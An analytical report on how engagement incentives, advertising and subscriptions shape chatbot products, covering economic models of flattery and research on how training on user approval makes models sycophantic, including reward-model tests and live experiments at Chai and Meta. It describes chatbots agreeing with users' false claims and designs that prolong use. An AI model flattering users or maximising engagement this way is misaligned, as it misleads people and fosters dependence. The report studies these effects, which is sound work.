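# Engagement incentives and loosened content rules in conversational AI: how they shape products and what is known of the effects on users

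## How chatbots are paid for, measured and moderated

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Those in wide use today run on large language models, statistical systems that write by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. OpenAI brought the technology to a mass audience with ChatGPT in November 2022, and well over a billion people now use chatbots. People use them to draft letters, write code and look things up, and also for comfort, company and advice about their marriages.

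Companies that offer chatbots generally earn more when people return often, stay long and pay. Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by visits, messages, time spent or return rate. Engagement optimisation means designing a product or training a model to increase engagement. The worry is that this will produce chatbots that flatter users, are hard to leave, or say and show things a more cautious company would block. The strength of this incentive depends a good deal on the product and on who pays for it.

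### Three kinds of product

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as general assistants for tasks. Companion apps such as Character.AI, Replika and Chai sell conversation with AI companions, which are chatbots that their makers present as friends, partners or characters and that people use mainly for the relationship. Replika gives each user one companion to name and shape, while Character.AI and Chai offer large catalogues of characters, many of which other users wrote. Other chatbots are built into social networks, including Meta AI in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Grok on X. Snapchat and TikTok also have chatbots.

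People also go to general assistants for emotional support, so these categories overlap in practice. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, defines a companion chatbot by how its maker designs and markets it, but largely drops the distinction for policy purposes. The commission traces the risks to the language model and to design features that all these products can share. That seems right about risk, but the distinction still matters for revenue. OpenAI could lose every user who comes for company and still have a large business selling to programmers and offices, but Replika could not.

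### Where the money comes from

ChatGPT is the main example here because more figures are public for OpenAI than for most of its rivals. In December 2026 it had 1.2 billion weekly users, including 100 million paying subscribers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's plan to list its shares. That is eleven free users for every subscriber. Each answer uses computing power, so free users cost the company money until they subscribe or someone else pays for them.

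Advertisers have paid for some chatbots since February 2026. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) describes how OpenAI's free users could avoid the ads when they launched, either by upgrading to a paid plan or by turning the ads off and accepting fewer messages a day. On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the company's ad income at an annualised run rate of $1 billion. An annualised run rate scales revenue from a short period up to twelve months. That period can be as short as one day, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

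The newest figure for ChatGPT advertising is an annualized run rate of $3 billion, which OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave in early December after the Cyber Monday sales. That was up from $2 billion before the holidays, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Friar also cautioned that the higher figure extrapolates from a single peak shopping day, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026), so $2 billion is the safer one to use. At $2 billion, advertising makes up roughly 4% of OpenAI's total run rate, which Forlini reports is about $50 billion.

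OpenAI's plans are far larger. It told investors to expect $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published in April. The 2026 target looks out of reach. Even under the generous assumptions that ads brought in money at an annual rate of $1 billion from their launch through August, $2 billion from September through November, and $3 billion in December, the year's total would be only about $1.3 billion.

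OpenAI writes that advertisers in most ChatGPT campaigns bid for clicks or for outcomes such as a sale. An hour of talk about a break-up offers little to click on, so ad income probably depends more on shopping questions than on hours of use. The system chooses ads based on the current conversation and, depending on country and settings, the user's wider activity in ChatGPT. OpenAI states that it keeps ads separate from answers and that they do not influence ChatGPT's replies. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to personalise the ads they see across its apps, as Ji and colleagues note, so a chat can earn Meta money even if no ad appears in it.

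Companion apps sell subscriptions and in-app purchases, which are small payments for extras such as voice calls, virtual clothes or more messages. Their income depends directly on users' attachment, since they are selling more of the relationship. OpenAI's business customers, by contrast, pay for office accounts or by volume for access to its models, and employers mostly want the work finished. These customers are a growing part of the company. OpenAI told investors that revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 as demand picked up for newer models and for business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

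A company that spends more than it earns can also raise money from investors, who have tended to follow user growth, so new users can help it attract funding years before they bring in revenue. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and is struggling to close a $20 billion funding round. The $100 billion ad forecast that OpenAI showed investors assumed 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030, more than twice the present number.

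That may be changing at OpenAI. On 3 December its president, Greg Brockman, told staff to treat revenue rather than weekly users as the most important measure. He wrote that user counts "require a second step to turn into revenue". The company presumably now puts less value on idle visits and more on users who pay or click. Whether this weakens or strengthens the incentive to flatter people depends on who pays and why, which economists have begun to model.

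### What companies count

The basic measure is active users, the number of people who use a product in a day, a week or a month. It is crude because someone who asks for one recipe a week and someone who talks to a companion for four hours every night each add one to the weekly total. To distinguish light from heavy use, companies also track messages sent, time spent, and the ratio of daily to monthly users, which rises as a product becomes a habit. Retention is the share of users still using a product a set time after signing up, often a day, a week or thirty days.

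Companies choose between designs by running A/B tests, in which they give randomly chosen users a different version of the product and compare the versions' effects. For example, the maker of a companion app might test whether its characters should end every reply with a question by randomly assigning half of 200,000 new users to a version that does this. Suppose that after thirty days 41% of that half still use the app, compared with 40% of the others. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of around 0.2 percentage points between groups this large, so the questions almost certainly caused the one-point difference, and the company adopts them.

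Medical researchers test drugs the same way, and the method is very good at finding causes. But the app measured only retention. Nobody asked the extra thousand people whether they were glad to still be there, though they may have been. If the questions worked by making it awkward to leave, critics would call them a dark pattern, meaning a design that steers users into choices that serve the company against their own interest. JCOTS lists prolonged conversations and weak ways of ending them among the design features associated with emotional harm, though the commission concedes that there is little evidence yet of cause and effect across whole populations.

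### Two sets of rules

Content moderation is the setting and enforcing of rules on what a platform's users may post. It happens mostly after something is posted. For example, someone uploads a picture, a user or an automatic system flags it, and the platform leaves it up, hides it or takes it down. Output rules are a company's limits on what its own AI may say or generate. The company can set them in training, in standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and in filters that check a request or a reply. Looser moderation allows more of what users make, while looser output rules let the company's own software produce more kinds of material, such as erotic stories or images.

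An assistant that answers one person in private mainly needs output rules, while a chatbot inside a social network is also subject to moderation rules. If a user on X asks Grok, in a public reply, to alter a photograph of a stranger, the output rules set by X's owner determine whether Grok produces the picture. If it does, the picture becomes a post on X, and the moderation rules determine whether it stays up and how far it spreads. Strict rules of one kind don't make up for lax rules of the other. Tight limits on Grok don't stop people from uploading pictures they made with other tools, and quick removal does little for a victim whose picture thousands have already copied. The same company writes both sets of rules and profits from the traffic, which is part of why rule changes at Meta and at Grok's developer have drawn so much attention.

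Companion apps with user-written characters have a similar problem. A user posts the character's description, but everything the character then says is the company's output.

### Training, sycophancy and dependence

A model acquires its manner through two stages of training. The developer first has it predict the next word in an enormous body of text, including books and websites, and adjusts its internal numbers (its weights) to improve the predictions. The resulting model can continue almost any text but isn't yet much of an assistant. In the second stage, the model writes answers, each answer gets a score, called a reward signal, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores may come from paid raters, another model that imitates raters, automatic checks on whether code runs, or users pressing a thumbs-up button. If people give higher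 scores to answers that agree with them, training makes agreement more likely, even if nobody tells the model to flatter. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after something like this happened.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user more than the facts warrant. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that researchers measure it in ways that don't always match. Some count how often a model goes along with a false claim. Others look at whether it takes the user's side in a personal conflict, supports the user's existing politics, or fails to question how the user has framed a problem. Ibrahim and colleagues compare a chatbot that actively affirms the user's views with one that stays impartial.

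These differences affect what a result means. If the user was in the right, a chatbot that says so is sycophantic by the affirmation measure but correct by the definition above. Researchers can check a false claim against the facts, but they usually can't establish who was right in a quarrel between sisters because they, like the chatbot, have heard only one sister's account.

Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that the user finds hard to reduce. Heavy use alone doesn't qualify. Someone who talks to Replika for two hours a day but drops it without trouble on holiday is not dependent, while someone who uses it for twenty minutes a day and has tried several times to stop may well be. A company's usage records contain time spent but not failed attempts to stop, so researchers studying dependence have to ask users about it.

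### How many people use chatbots for company or advice

In a 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, about half of American adults used chatbots, a quarter of them almost daily or more, and 14% used them for companionship or emotional support. JCOTS cites those numbers alongside one from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that around a third of respondents had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. Ibrahim and colleagues cite figures showing that 12% of American teenagers and over 20% of young adults turn to chatbots for personal support.

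For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and a Harvard economist classified 1.58 million messages that adults sent between May 2024 and July 2025. By the end of that period, about 73% of messages were probably unrelated to work, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study. The largest categories were practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%), none of which suggests companionship. However, JCOTS reports that researchers who track what people write online about their chatbot use have found therapy and companionship to be the top use two years in a row.

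Much of this disagreement comes from counting people in surveys but messages in usage records. A woman who sends a hundred messages a week, two of them about her divorce, counts as a full case in a survey, but those two messages are only 2% of her traffic in the records. Percentages also depend on the base, since 14% of all American adults is about 28% of those who use chatbots. A survey question about the past year includes people who turned to a chatbot on a single bad night. Wording matters too, because "companionship", "emotional support" and "personal advice" overlap without being the same, and a request for help in apologising to a brother could be classified as writing or as practical guidance.

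The sources also differ in coverage. The OpenAI sample, which is well over a year old, excluded people under 18 and business accounts. It also contained nothing from Character.AI or Replika, where most conversations would almost by definition count as companionship. Online posts overrepresent companionship, because people often write about a chatbot that helped them through a bereavement but rarely about one that reformatted a spreadsheet.

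The Pew figure, about one in seven, is probably the best single estimate of how many American adults use chatbots for company or comfort. More must ask for personal advice in a looser sense, though nobody has a good figure for that. These totals also don't separate people who have confided in a chatbot once or twice from the likely much smaller group who have something like a relationship with one.

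## Economic models of when engagement and looser rules pay

Economists study incentives like these with small mathematical models, in which a company picks the design or price that best serves its goal and users respond by fixed rules. They can use such a model to prove that a conflict between company and user is possible and to identify what it depends on. Estimating how big the conflict is at OpenAI or Replika also requires measurements, most of which the companies hold.

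### How time spent can rise while the benefit falls

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider an online platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. It can't observe happiness, so it measures how long they stay instead. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

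Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with an impulsive side and a reflective side, and treat the reflective side's judgement as what the user really wants. Posts or videos arrive one at a time. Each item is worth v on average while the reflective side is interested, and every item uses up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective side stays interested with probability q. The impulsive side doesn't weigh anything up. With probability p, an item hooks it and the user goes straight on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".

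A visit therefore has a worthwhile stretch, followed by an unwanted one in which the user has had enough but keeps going. Adding the two together gives:

- expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- expected net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is one half. With no moreishness (p = 0), the user looks at two items on average and gets a benefit of 4. At p = 0.5 the visit grows to three items and the benefit drops to 3. At p = 0.8 the visit lasts six items and the benefit is zero. If p goes any higher, the user's reflective side, which decides whether to visit, stays away. A platform that keeps raising p therefore sees visits triple in length and concludes that users like the changes, then loses those users once p passes 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, the level that maximises time spent leaves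 the user with no net benefit.

Other changes are harmless, such as finding content that people value more and that holds their interest for longer. Users then spend more time and benefit more, but visit lengths alone aren't enough to tell which kind of change the platform has made. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when the most engaging design isn't the best one for users, it must either be more moreish than the best one or hold interest longer while giving less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that spreads a recipe over five messages would also fit the second case, and one that ends every reply with a teaser would fit the first. But if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to the best outcome for users.

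They also suggest ways for a company to check whether longer visits are a good sign. It can survey people after visits to see whether longer ones leave them more or less satisfied. It can suggest a break during a visit and count how many people leave. It can also track how many people visit, since longer visits by fewer people are a bad sign.

That last check implies that retention is a better guide to welfare than time spent, because in this model the reflective side decides whether to come back. I trust this less for companion apps, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users don't change, and they name habit formation as something their model leaves out. The model doesn't include people who are emotionally dependent on a chatbot and return against their own better judgement. The model also fits a feed that plays the next video automatically better than a chatbot, whose user has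 to type something to continue and so gets a chance to stop.

### What a flattering version is worth

The platform in Kleinberg's model does not seek profit. The following example, which uses invented numbers, adds a profit motive. A company is choosing between a balanced chatbot and a flattering one. The flattering version raises the average user's messages from 300 to 400 a month and monthly retention from 90% to 92%. Each message costs the company 0.1 cents in computing. The company can either show ads, which earn 0.3 cents per message, or show no ads and charge $20 a month.

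Lifetime value is what a company expects to earn from a user before they leave. In the simplest version, it equals the monthly margin per user divided by (1 − monthly retention). The average user stays 10 months at 90% retention and 12.5 months at 92%.

| Who pays | Version | Monthly margin | Lifetime value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | Balanced | $0.60 | $6 |
| Advertisers | Flattering | $0.80 | $10 |
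| Subscriber | Balanced | $19.70 | $197 |
| Subscriber | Flattering | $19.60 | $245 |

Flattery earns the company more with either ads or a subscription, but for different reasons. With ads, the extra messages alone would raise a user's lifetime value from $6 to $8. With a subscription, they would lower it from $197 to $196, because they cost money and bring in no revenue, but better retention alone would raise it to about $246. Retention is worth more with a subscription because each month a user stays brings in nearly $20, compared with less than $1 with ads.

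The ad-funded company would still profit from flattery if it drove some people away and retention fell to 87%, because those who stayed would send more messages. The subscription company would profit only if retention rose, though a rise of about 0.05 percentage points would be enough. A trial on 200,000 users couldn't reliably detect a change that small.

The whole example depends on the assumed two-point gain in retention. People might enjoy flattery for a week and then tire of it. Experiments can measure which version people prefer at first, but it is harder to find out whether they stay for months.

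Now suppose the flattering version also brings legal risk, because it sometimes encourages a user's delusion or plan for self-harm. The ad-funded company should return to the balanced version if this adds more than $4 per user in expected costs, and the subscription company should do so if it adds more than $48. If each successful claim costs $10 million, those thresholds equal one extra claim per 2.5 million users and one per roughly 208,000. The subscription company will therefore accept twelve times the risk, because it earns more from each user. The calculation includes only costs the company expects to pay, so injuries that don't lead to lawsuits don't affect the decision. How much companies would actually have to pay depends on the courts.

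### Ads and subscriptions together

Real companies often sell both. Ji and colleagues model a monopoly chatbot company that sets all its plans at once, choosing the answer quality, amount of advertising and price of each. People differ in how much they value quality. Ads reduce the quality they experience, for instance because they trust a sponsored comparison less or hold back private details. But better answers make the ads worth more, since a chatbot that interprets a question well can match it with a more relevant product.

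The best menu for the company splits people into up to four groups. With the values used in one of the paper's charts, the formulas imply that the quarter of people who value quality least get a minimal service that is full of ads and of no real use to them. The next 42% get a useful service with the maximum amount of advertising, the next 18% get fewer ads, and the top 15% get no ads. If the company could sell only subscriptions, the bottom half would get nothing useful.

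In this case everyone in the 42% group gains from ads, and the top third lose, including people who never see an ad. The price a company can charge for its ad-free plan depends on how good the next plan down is. Ads make the middle plans worse, so fewer ad-free subscribers would switch down, and the company can charge more for the same ad-free service. Ji and colleagues find that the combined gains of the company and users always rise within the range they study, though users as a group can end up worse off.

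In the model, a cap on chatbot ads can leave users better off than an outright ban. In one numerical case, users' total benefit is 0.032 with unlimited ads, 0.042 with a ban and 0.049 with a cap at 78% of the maximum load. The cap limits the damage to answers while leaving the company some reason to pay for good ones. In other cases, tightening the limit slightly hurts users, because people at the bottom lose useful service.

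The model leaves out flattery and compulsive use, so it can't show whether ads encourage either. Unlike the simpler example, it does give an ad-funded company a reason to make free answers good. But Ji and colleagues assume that better answers raise ad income. They cite how Google, Microsoft and OpenAI match ads as motivation for this assumption, and acknowledge that those practices don't establish it. If ad income depends on users' trust rather than on the quality of answers, the same mathematics would give a company a reason to build trust that its answers don't deserve.

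Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model when a company should show ads in "generative engines", their term for chatbots and AI search summaries that answer questions directly. Showing a free user an ad with an answer earns money immediately but makes the person a little less likely to return. Leaving the ad out forgoes that revenue but adds to the good experience that eventually leads people to subscribe. In their model, the company does best by showing an ad only when it earns more now than the company expects to lose later.

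The cutoff shifts toward ad-free answers when users dislike ads more, the company gives more weight to the future, or rivals are stronger. For users close to subscribing, a higher subscription price or a higher cost of serving free users also shifts it that way. In simulations with ad-sensitive users, a company that always showed ads earned 1.40 units, one that never did earned 8.42, and one that followed the optimal rule earned 9.19. Pursuing short-run ad revenue can therefore reduce a company's overall earnings, at least if annoyed users do leave.

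Zhang and colleagues also prove that the most profitable choice and the best choice for the company and users combined can differ only when the company is close to indifferent between showing an ad and leaving it out. But at the weight on the future that they use in their simulations, their formula guarantees agreement only if the company's preference is worth at least 40 times the most that a user can gain or lose from a single answer. The two may well agree more often than that. Their model also counts every ad-free answer that a user engages with as good experience, even if the answer is flattering, so the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues describe can't arise in it.

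### From moderating posts to setting output rules

Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, ask how strictly a social network should moderate content to maximize profit. Their model ranks users from 0 to 1 by how extreme their posts are, where extreme content includes violence, hate speech and sexual material. They assume that users dislike reading posts more extreme than their own. Removing the most extreme users loses the revenue they bring but attracts milder users, so a network moderates partly to choose its users.

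An example with invented values in their formulas shows how a network's source of income affects its moderation. Reading the network is worth 0.3 to everyone, before subtracting the effect of unpleasant posts, and nobody benefits from posting. Without moderation, only the most extreme 37% of people join. A network funded by ads maximizes its number of users by barring the most extreme 23%, and everyone else joins. A subscription network bars 55%, because the people who remain will pay more for a more pleasant place.

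Liu and colleagues also find, more generally, that an ad-funded network is more likely to moderate than a subscription one, but does so less strictly. It may have no incentive to improve its moderation technology, since better technology can shrink its audience. Both kinds of network moderate in more situations than a planner who weighs everyone's welfare would. When they do moderate, the ad-funded network is more lenient than the planner would be, and the subscription network is stricter.

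Much of this mechanism disappears when the rules cover a chatbot's own output in a private conversation. No milder user has to read someone else's erotic story, so allowing it doesn't drive anyone away, except through publicity. The company can keep a cautious setting for most people and sell a looser one to adults who ask. On this reasoning, a subscription could encourage looser rules for a companion app, the reverse of its effect in the social network. Grok's public replies on X are different, because other people see them and may leave.

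A social network gets its posts from users for free, but a chatbot company pays to generate every answer, and usually pays far more for a picture or a video than for text. Looser rules could therefore be expensive if they mostly attract free users who generate thousands of images, though selling the same images as a paid extra can be very profitable. The company may also face legal claims that a network hosting a stranger's post would not, because its own system produces the material. The risk of such claims adds a cost per user, like the one in the flattery example, that could outweigh the income from the loosest settings even if most customers wanted them.

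A social network that improves its filters catches more posts and can lose the people who wrote them. A chatbot company may instead gain from better technology, because a reliable way to tell adults from children could let it sell more explicit material with less risk. It might still not apply the age checks strictly, since it would lose sales by wrongly blocking adults and, until someone noticed, gain customers by wrongly admitting teenagers.

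### Flattery without a reward for agreement

Cheng and Reshidi (2026) show in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* that a company could have reason to slant answers toward users' opinions even if nobody rewarded agreement, so training on people's approval isn't the only possible source of sycophancy.

In their model, a company advertises its chatbot as excellent, and a user asks about a subject on which the chatbot is weaker. She already has an opinion and doesn't know how reliable the chatbot is on that subject. The company wants her to believe the chatbot is as good as advertised. Before any user asks a question, the company commits to a rule for turning the chatbot's honest estimate into an answer. An answer is sycophantic if it is closer to the user's opinion than the honest estimate is, and exaggerated if it is farther away.

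Suppose a user thinks that a diet takes off 2 kg, give or take another 2 kg. An excellent source has strong evidence and will often give an answer far from her guess, while a weak source should stay close to it, perhaps at 3 kg. To pass for excellent, the weak source has to give a bolder answer than its evidence supports. With the precision values in Cheng and Reshidi's illustration, the answer that serves the company best is about 3.8 kg if she never checks and 3.2 kg if she checks a quarter of all answers at random. Even if she checks every answer, it is slightly too high, at about 3.1 kg.

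People tend to accept answers they expected and check those that surprise them, rather than checking at random. This gives answers near a user's opinion an advantage, because she is less likely to discover that they are inaccurate. If the chance that she checks rises from zero for unsurprising answers toward a quarter for surprising ones, the company's best rule shades about 85% of the chatbot's estimates toward her opinion, and the 3 kg estimate is reported as less than 3 kg. The rule still exaggerates the most surprising estimates.

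If this is right, removing thumbs-up ratings from training won't eliminate the entire incentive to flatter. Neither will telling people to check everything, which only replaces flattery with exaggeration. The incentive to flatter weakens when the chatbot is nearly as good as advertised on the subject. It spreads to more subjects as the advertised standard rises, so impressive results in mathematics could make a chatbot more sycophantic about diets.

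The model assumes a lot of the user, who must know the company's rule and draw perfect inferences from it. It also assumes that the company cares only about looking reliable. There's no evidence that any company has reasoned this way, but if people leave after catching an error, a company that keeps whichever version loses fewer users could adopt the same rule without intending to. The result also concerns factual estimates, so it doesn't explain why an AI companion would tell someone that their ex was entirely to blame.

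Comparison between chatbots can push toward honesty instead. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who chooses between answers from two chatbots, only one of which has any information about the truth. Each gains only if the judge picks it. In the best outcome for the judge, the informed chatbot tells the truth, because she favours the more extreme answer when both look plausible, which removes the advantage of giving a safe answer. The uninformed chatbot may still lean toward whatever she finds plausible. Other outcomes are possible, and this one depends on how the judge breaks ties. If she chooses at random, the incentive to pander returns. The model also doesn't cover someone who confides in a single companion every night, since that person isn't comparing its answers with another chatbot's.

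### What holds companies back

Computing cost is the most obvious limit on when engagement pays, and at present ad income may not cover it. OpenAI's $2 billion annualised ad income, spread over the 1.1 billion weekly users who don't subscribe, is about 15 cents per person per month. If each message cost 0.1 cents (an invented figure), 300 messages a month would cost 30 cents, and the company would lose $1.50 on a free user over ten months. If flattery added 100 messages a month but no shopping, and people stayed longer, the loss would roughly double to $3.13.

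A flattered subscriber is worth $245 in the same example, so converting just one more free user in every 150 would cover the extra losses from flattering free users. If none of them ever subscribed, those losses would be a good reason not to flatter them. Cheaper computing will weaken that reason further. Computing costs barely discourage flattery for text on a $20 plan, since a subscriber would have to send 20,000 messages a month for those costs to equal the fee.

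Advertisers restrain companies in a different way, since many don't want their brand near explicit or disturbing material. Liu and colleagues contrast their model with Madio and Quinn's 2020 model, in which more of the disputed content raises users' overall demand and a platform moderates only to please advertisers. Madio and Quinn's model is probably the better starting point for erotic chatbots, whose customers want the material. It also suggests that this restraint weakens as advertising's share of a company's income falls. That share is roughly 4% at OpenAI and zero at a companion app that sells only subscriptions.

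Reputation matters most where people can tell that a product is bad and easily switch to another. A programmer whose code doesn't run can do both, but this is harder for someone whose AI companion has three years of their personal history and who may take its agreement as a sign of good judgement.

Business customers may be the strongest restraint on flattery and designing for engagement. An assistant that praises a faulty contract costs an employer money, and longer conversations cost it wages and sometimes usage fees. If a company sells the same model to offices and to the public, its growing business income gives it a reason to keep the model blunt for everyone. But it can also give the two groups different versions, or just different standing instructions, and flatter only the people who pay for companionship.

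## What happens when a model is trained on user approval

A company's honest attempt to please users can unintentionally make its chatbot flattering, whereas the economic models assume that the company chooses how flattering the chatbot should be. Researchers have looked for this unintended effect in raters' judgements, live products and simulations. OpenAI encountered it in April 2025 in ChatGPT's default model.

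### From a tap to a reward signal

When a user gives a chatbot's reply a thumbs-up, the company learns only that this user liked that reply, and most replies get no reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart. Companies therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would react to a reply. This model can score replies that no user has seen.

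The reward model learns to predict whatever the company records as the label. The label can be which of two answers to the same question a rater picked, or whether a user tapped a thumb or a heart. A company that wants longer conversations can label a reply 1 if the user sent at least two more messages after it, and 0 otherwise. This requires no extra data collection, because the company already stores the conversations.

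The company can use the reward model's scores to adjust the chatbot's weights. It can also leave the weights unchanged, have the chatbot write several replies to each message, and send the user the one that scores highest. This shortcut is called best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of replies.

### The training objective

Adjusting the weights to suit people's judgements usually goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard objective. For each message x, training looks for the model π that maximises:

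- E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is a reply, and π is the model, expressed as a set of probabilities, one for each reply it might write. r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the reply, and E[r(x, y)] is the average score over the replies that π writes. π₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is zero if they are the same and grows as they move apart. β sets how strongly training favors a high score over staying close to π₀, so a large β weakens the penalty for moving away. The penalty is there because a reward model is only a rough guide to what people want, and a chatbot far from its starting point may produce odd replies that score well but that people don't like.

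In the best solution, the new probability of each reply equals its old probability times e^(β × r(x, y)), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Flattery enters the formula only through r. Suppose a user insists that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user otherwise. Raters who see one reply of each kind pick the one that agrees 60% of the time. Reward models usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the odds that one reply beats another equal e raised to the difference in their scores. The odds here are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so agreement scores about 0.41 higher than correction. Training raises agreement to 27% with β = 1 and to 66% with β = 5. If raters had preferred the correction 60% of the time, training with β = 5 would have cut agreement to 3%.

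A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the model, in either direction. The starting model also matters, because one that never agreed with the claim before training would still never agree with it afterward.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They took factual questions in which the user either suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's own, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreeing replies earned the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-N sampling made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, so optimising for the score favoured correcting the user on most questions.

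They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message rates the answer, because someone with a false belief will tend to mark agreement as correct. They haven't tested this, but if it is true, a thumbs-up button would be a riskier source of rewards than independent raters. They propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false claim. This requires a detector that reliably recognises such replies, including those that agree only by implication, even as training favours the ones it misses.

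### Do raters prefer agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the starting point for most later work, though the models it tested are now outdated. It tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

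"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" examined whether human raters encourage sycophancy, using 15,000 pairs of replies that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature raised a reply's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful replies.

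Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive, sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still ranked the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because each sycophantic reply was the best of 4,096 attempts. Biased feedback and repetition of the user's mistakes increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while best-of-N sampling with the same reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed.

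Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) analyzed the same collection of ratings and two others in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguishing warranted from unwarranted agreement with the user. Ties were the most common result in all three collections. In the older one, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries. Raters often preferred the more agreeable reply in cases where the user was right.

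This weakens the claim that people simply like flattery and models learn to supply it. The exception comes from Chatbot Arena, which of the three collections is the most like a thumbs-up button. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, its voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Companies also use other models to score replies, which can introduce a little sycophancy even without user ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Nobody mentioned sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views". A small Llama model trained on the instructions for twenty such values wrongly went along with users in 39.9% of test cases on average,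 compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite of each value. The researchers had picked these twenty values because they seemed likely to increase sycophancy. Values chosen at random increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

Another explanation of sycophancy depends less on approval. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models revise their answers as new information comes up, and they give a user's unsupported assertion more weight than it deserves. When the same prompt also contained a contradicting claim from an apparently reliable source, models more often sided with the source than with the user. A tendency to please users would not by itself produce that result. If this account is right, removing sycophancy could also make a chatbot slower to accept a true correction. Ratings could still contribute by teaching a model to give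 users' assertions even more weight.

### Live tests at Chai and Meta

Ratings data can suggest what training will do, but live products show how customers respond. The companion app Chai published an early live test in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). Its chatbot ran on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model far weaker than anything in wide use today. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and a small reward model picked one. This was best-of-N sampling rather than training, because the chatbot's weights never changed.

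A thirty-day test compared three reward models, each used with its own group of new users, against a group whose chatbot had no reward model. The changes are relative, so if 10% of users in the group without a reward model were still active after a month, a 30% increase would bring that to 13%.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
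| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that prolonged conversations the most had the smallest benefit for retention. Users returned more for replies that satisfied them than for replies that only kept the conversation going. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' warning that longer visits and return visits can measure different things. It also suggests that a company seeking retention has some reason to care about quality.

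Irvine and colleagues also found that users asked for a different reply 8–9% less often with all three reward models. But they didn't check whether the selected replies were more flattering, or whether the users who stayed became lonelier or happier as a result. The paper is also unfinished, with the letter X in place of some figures.

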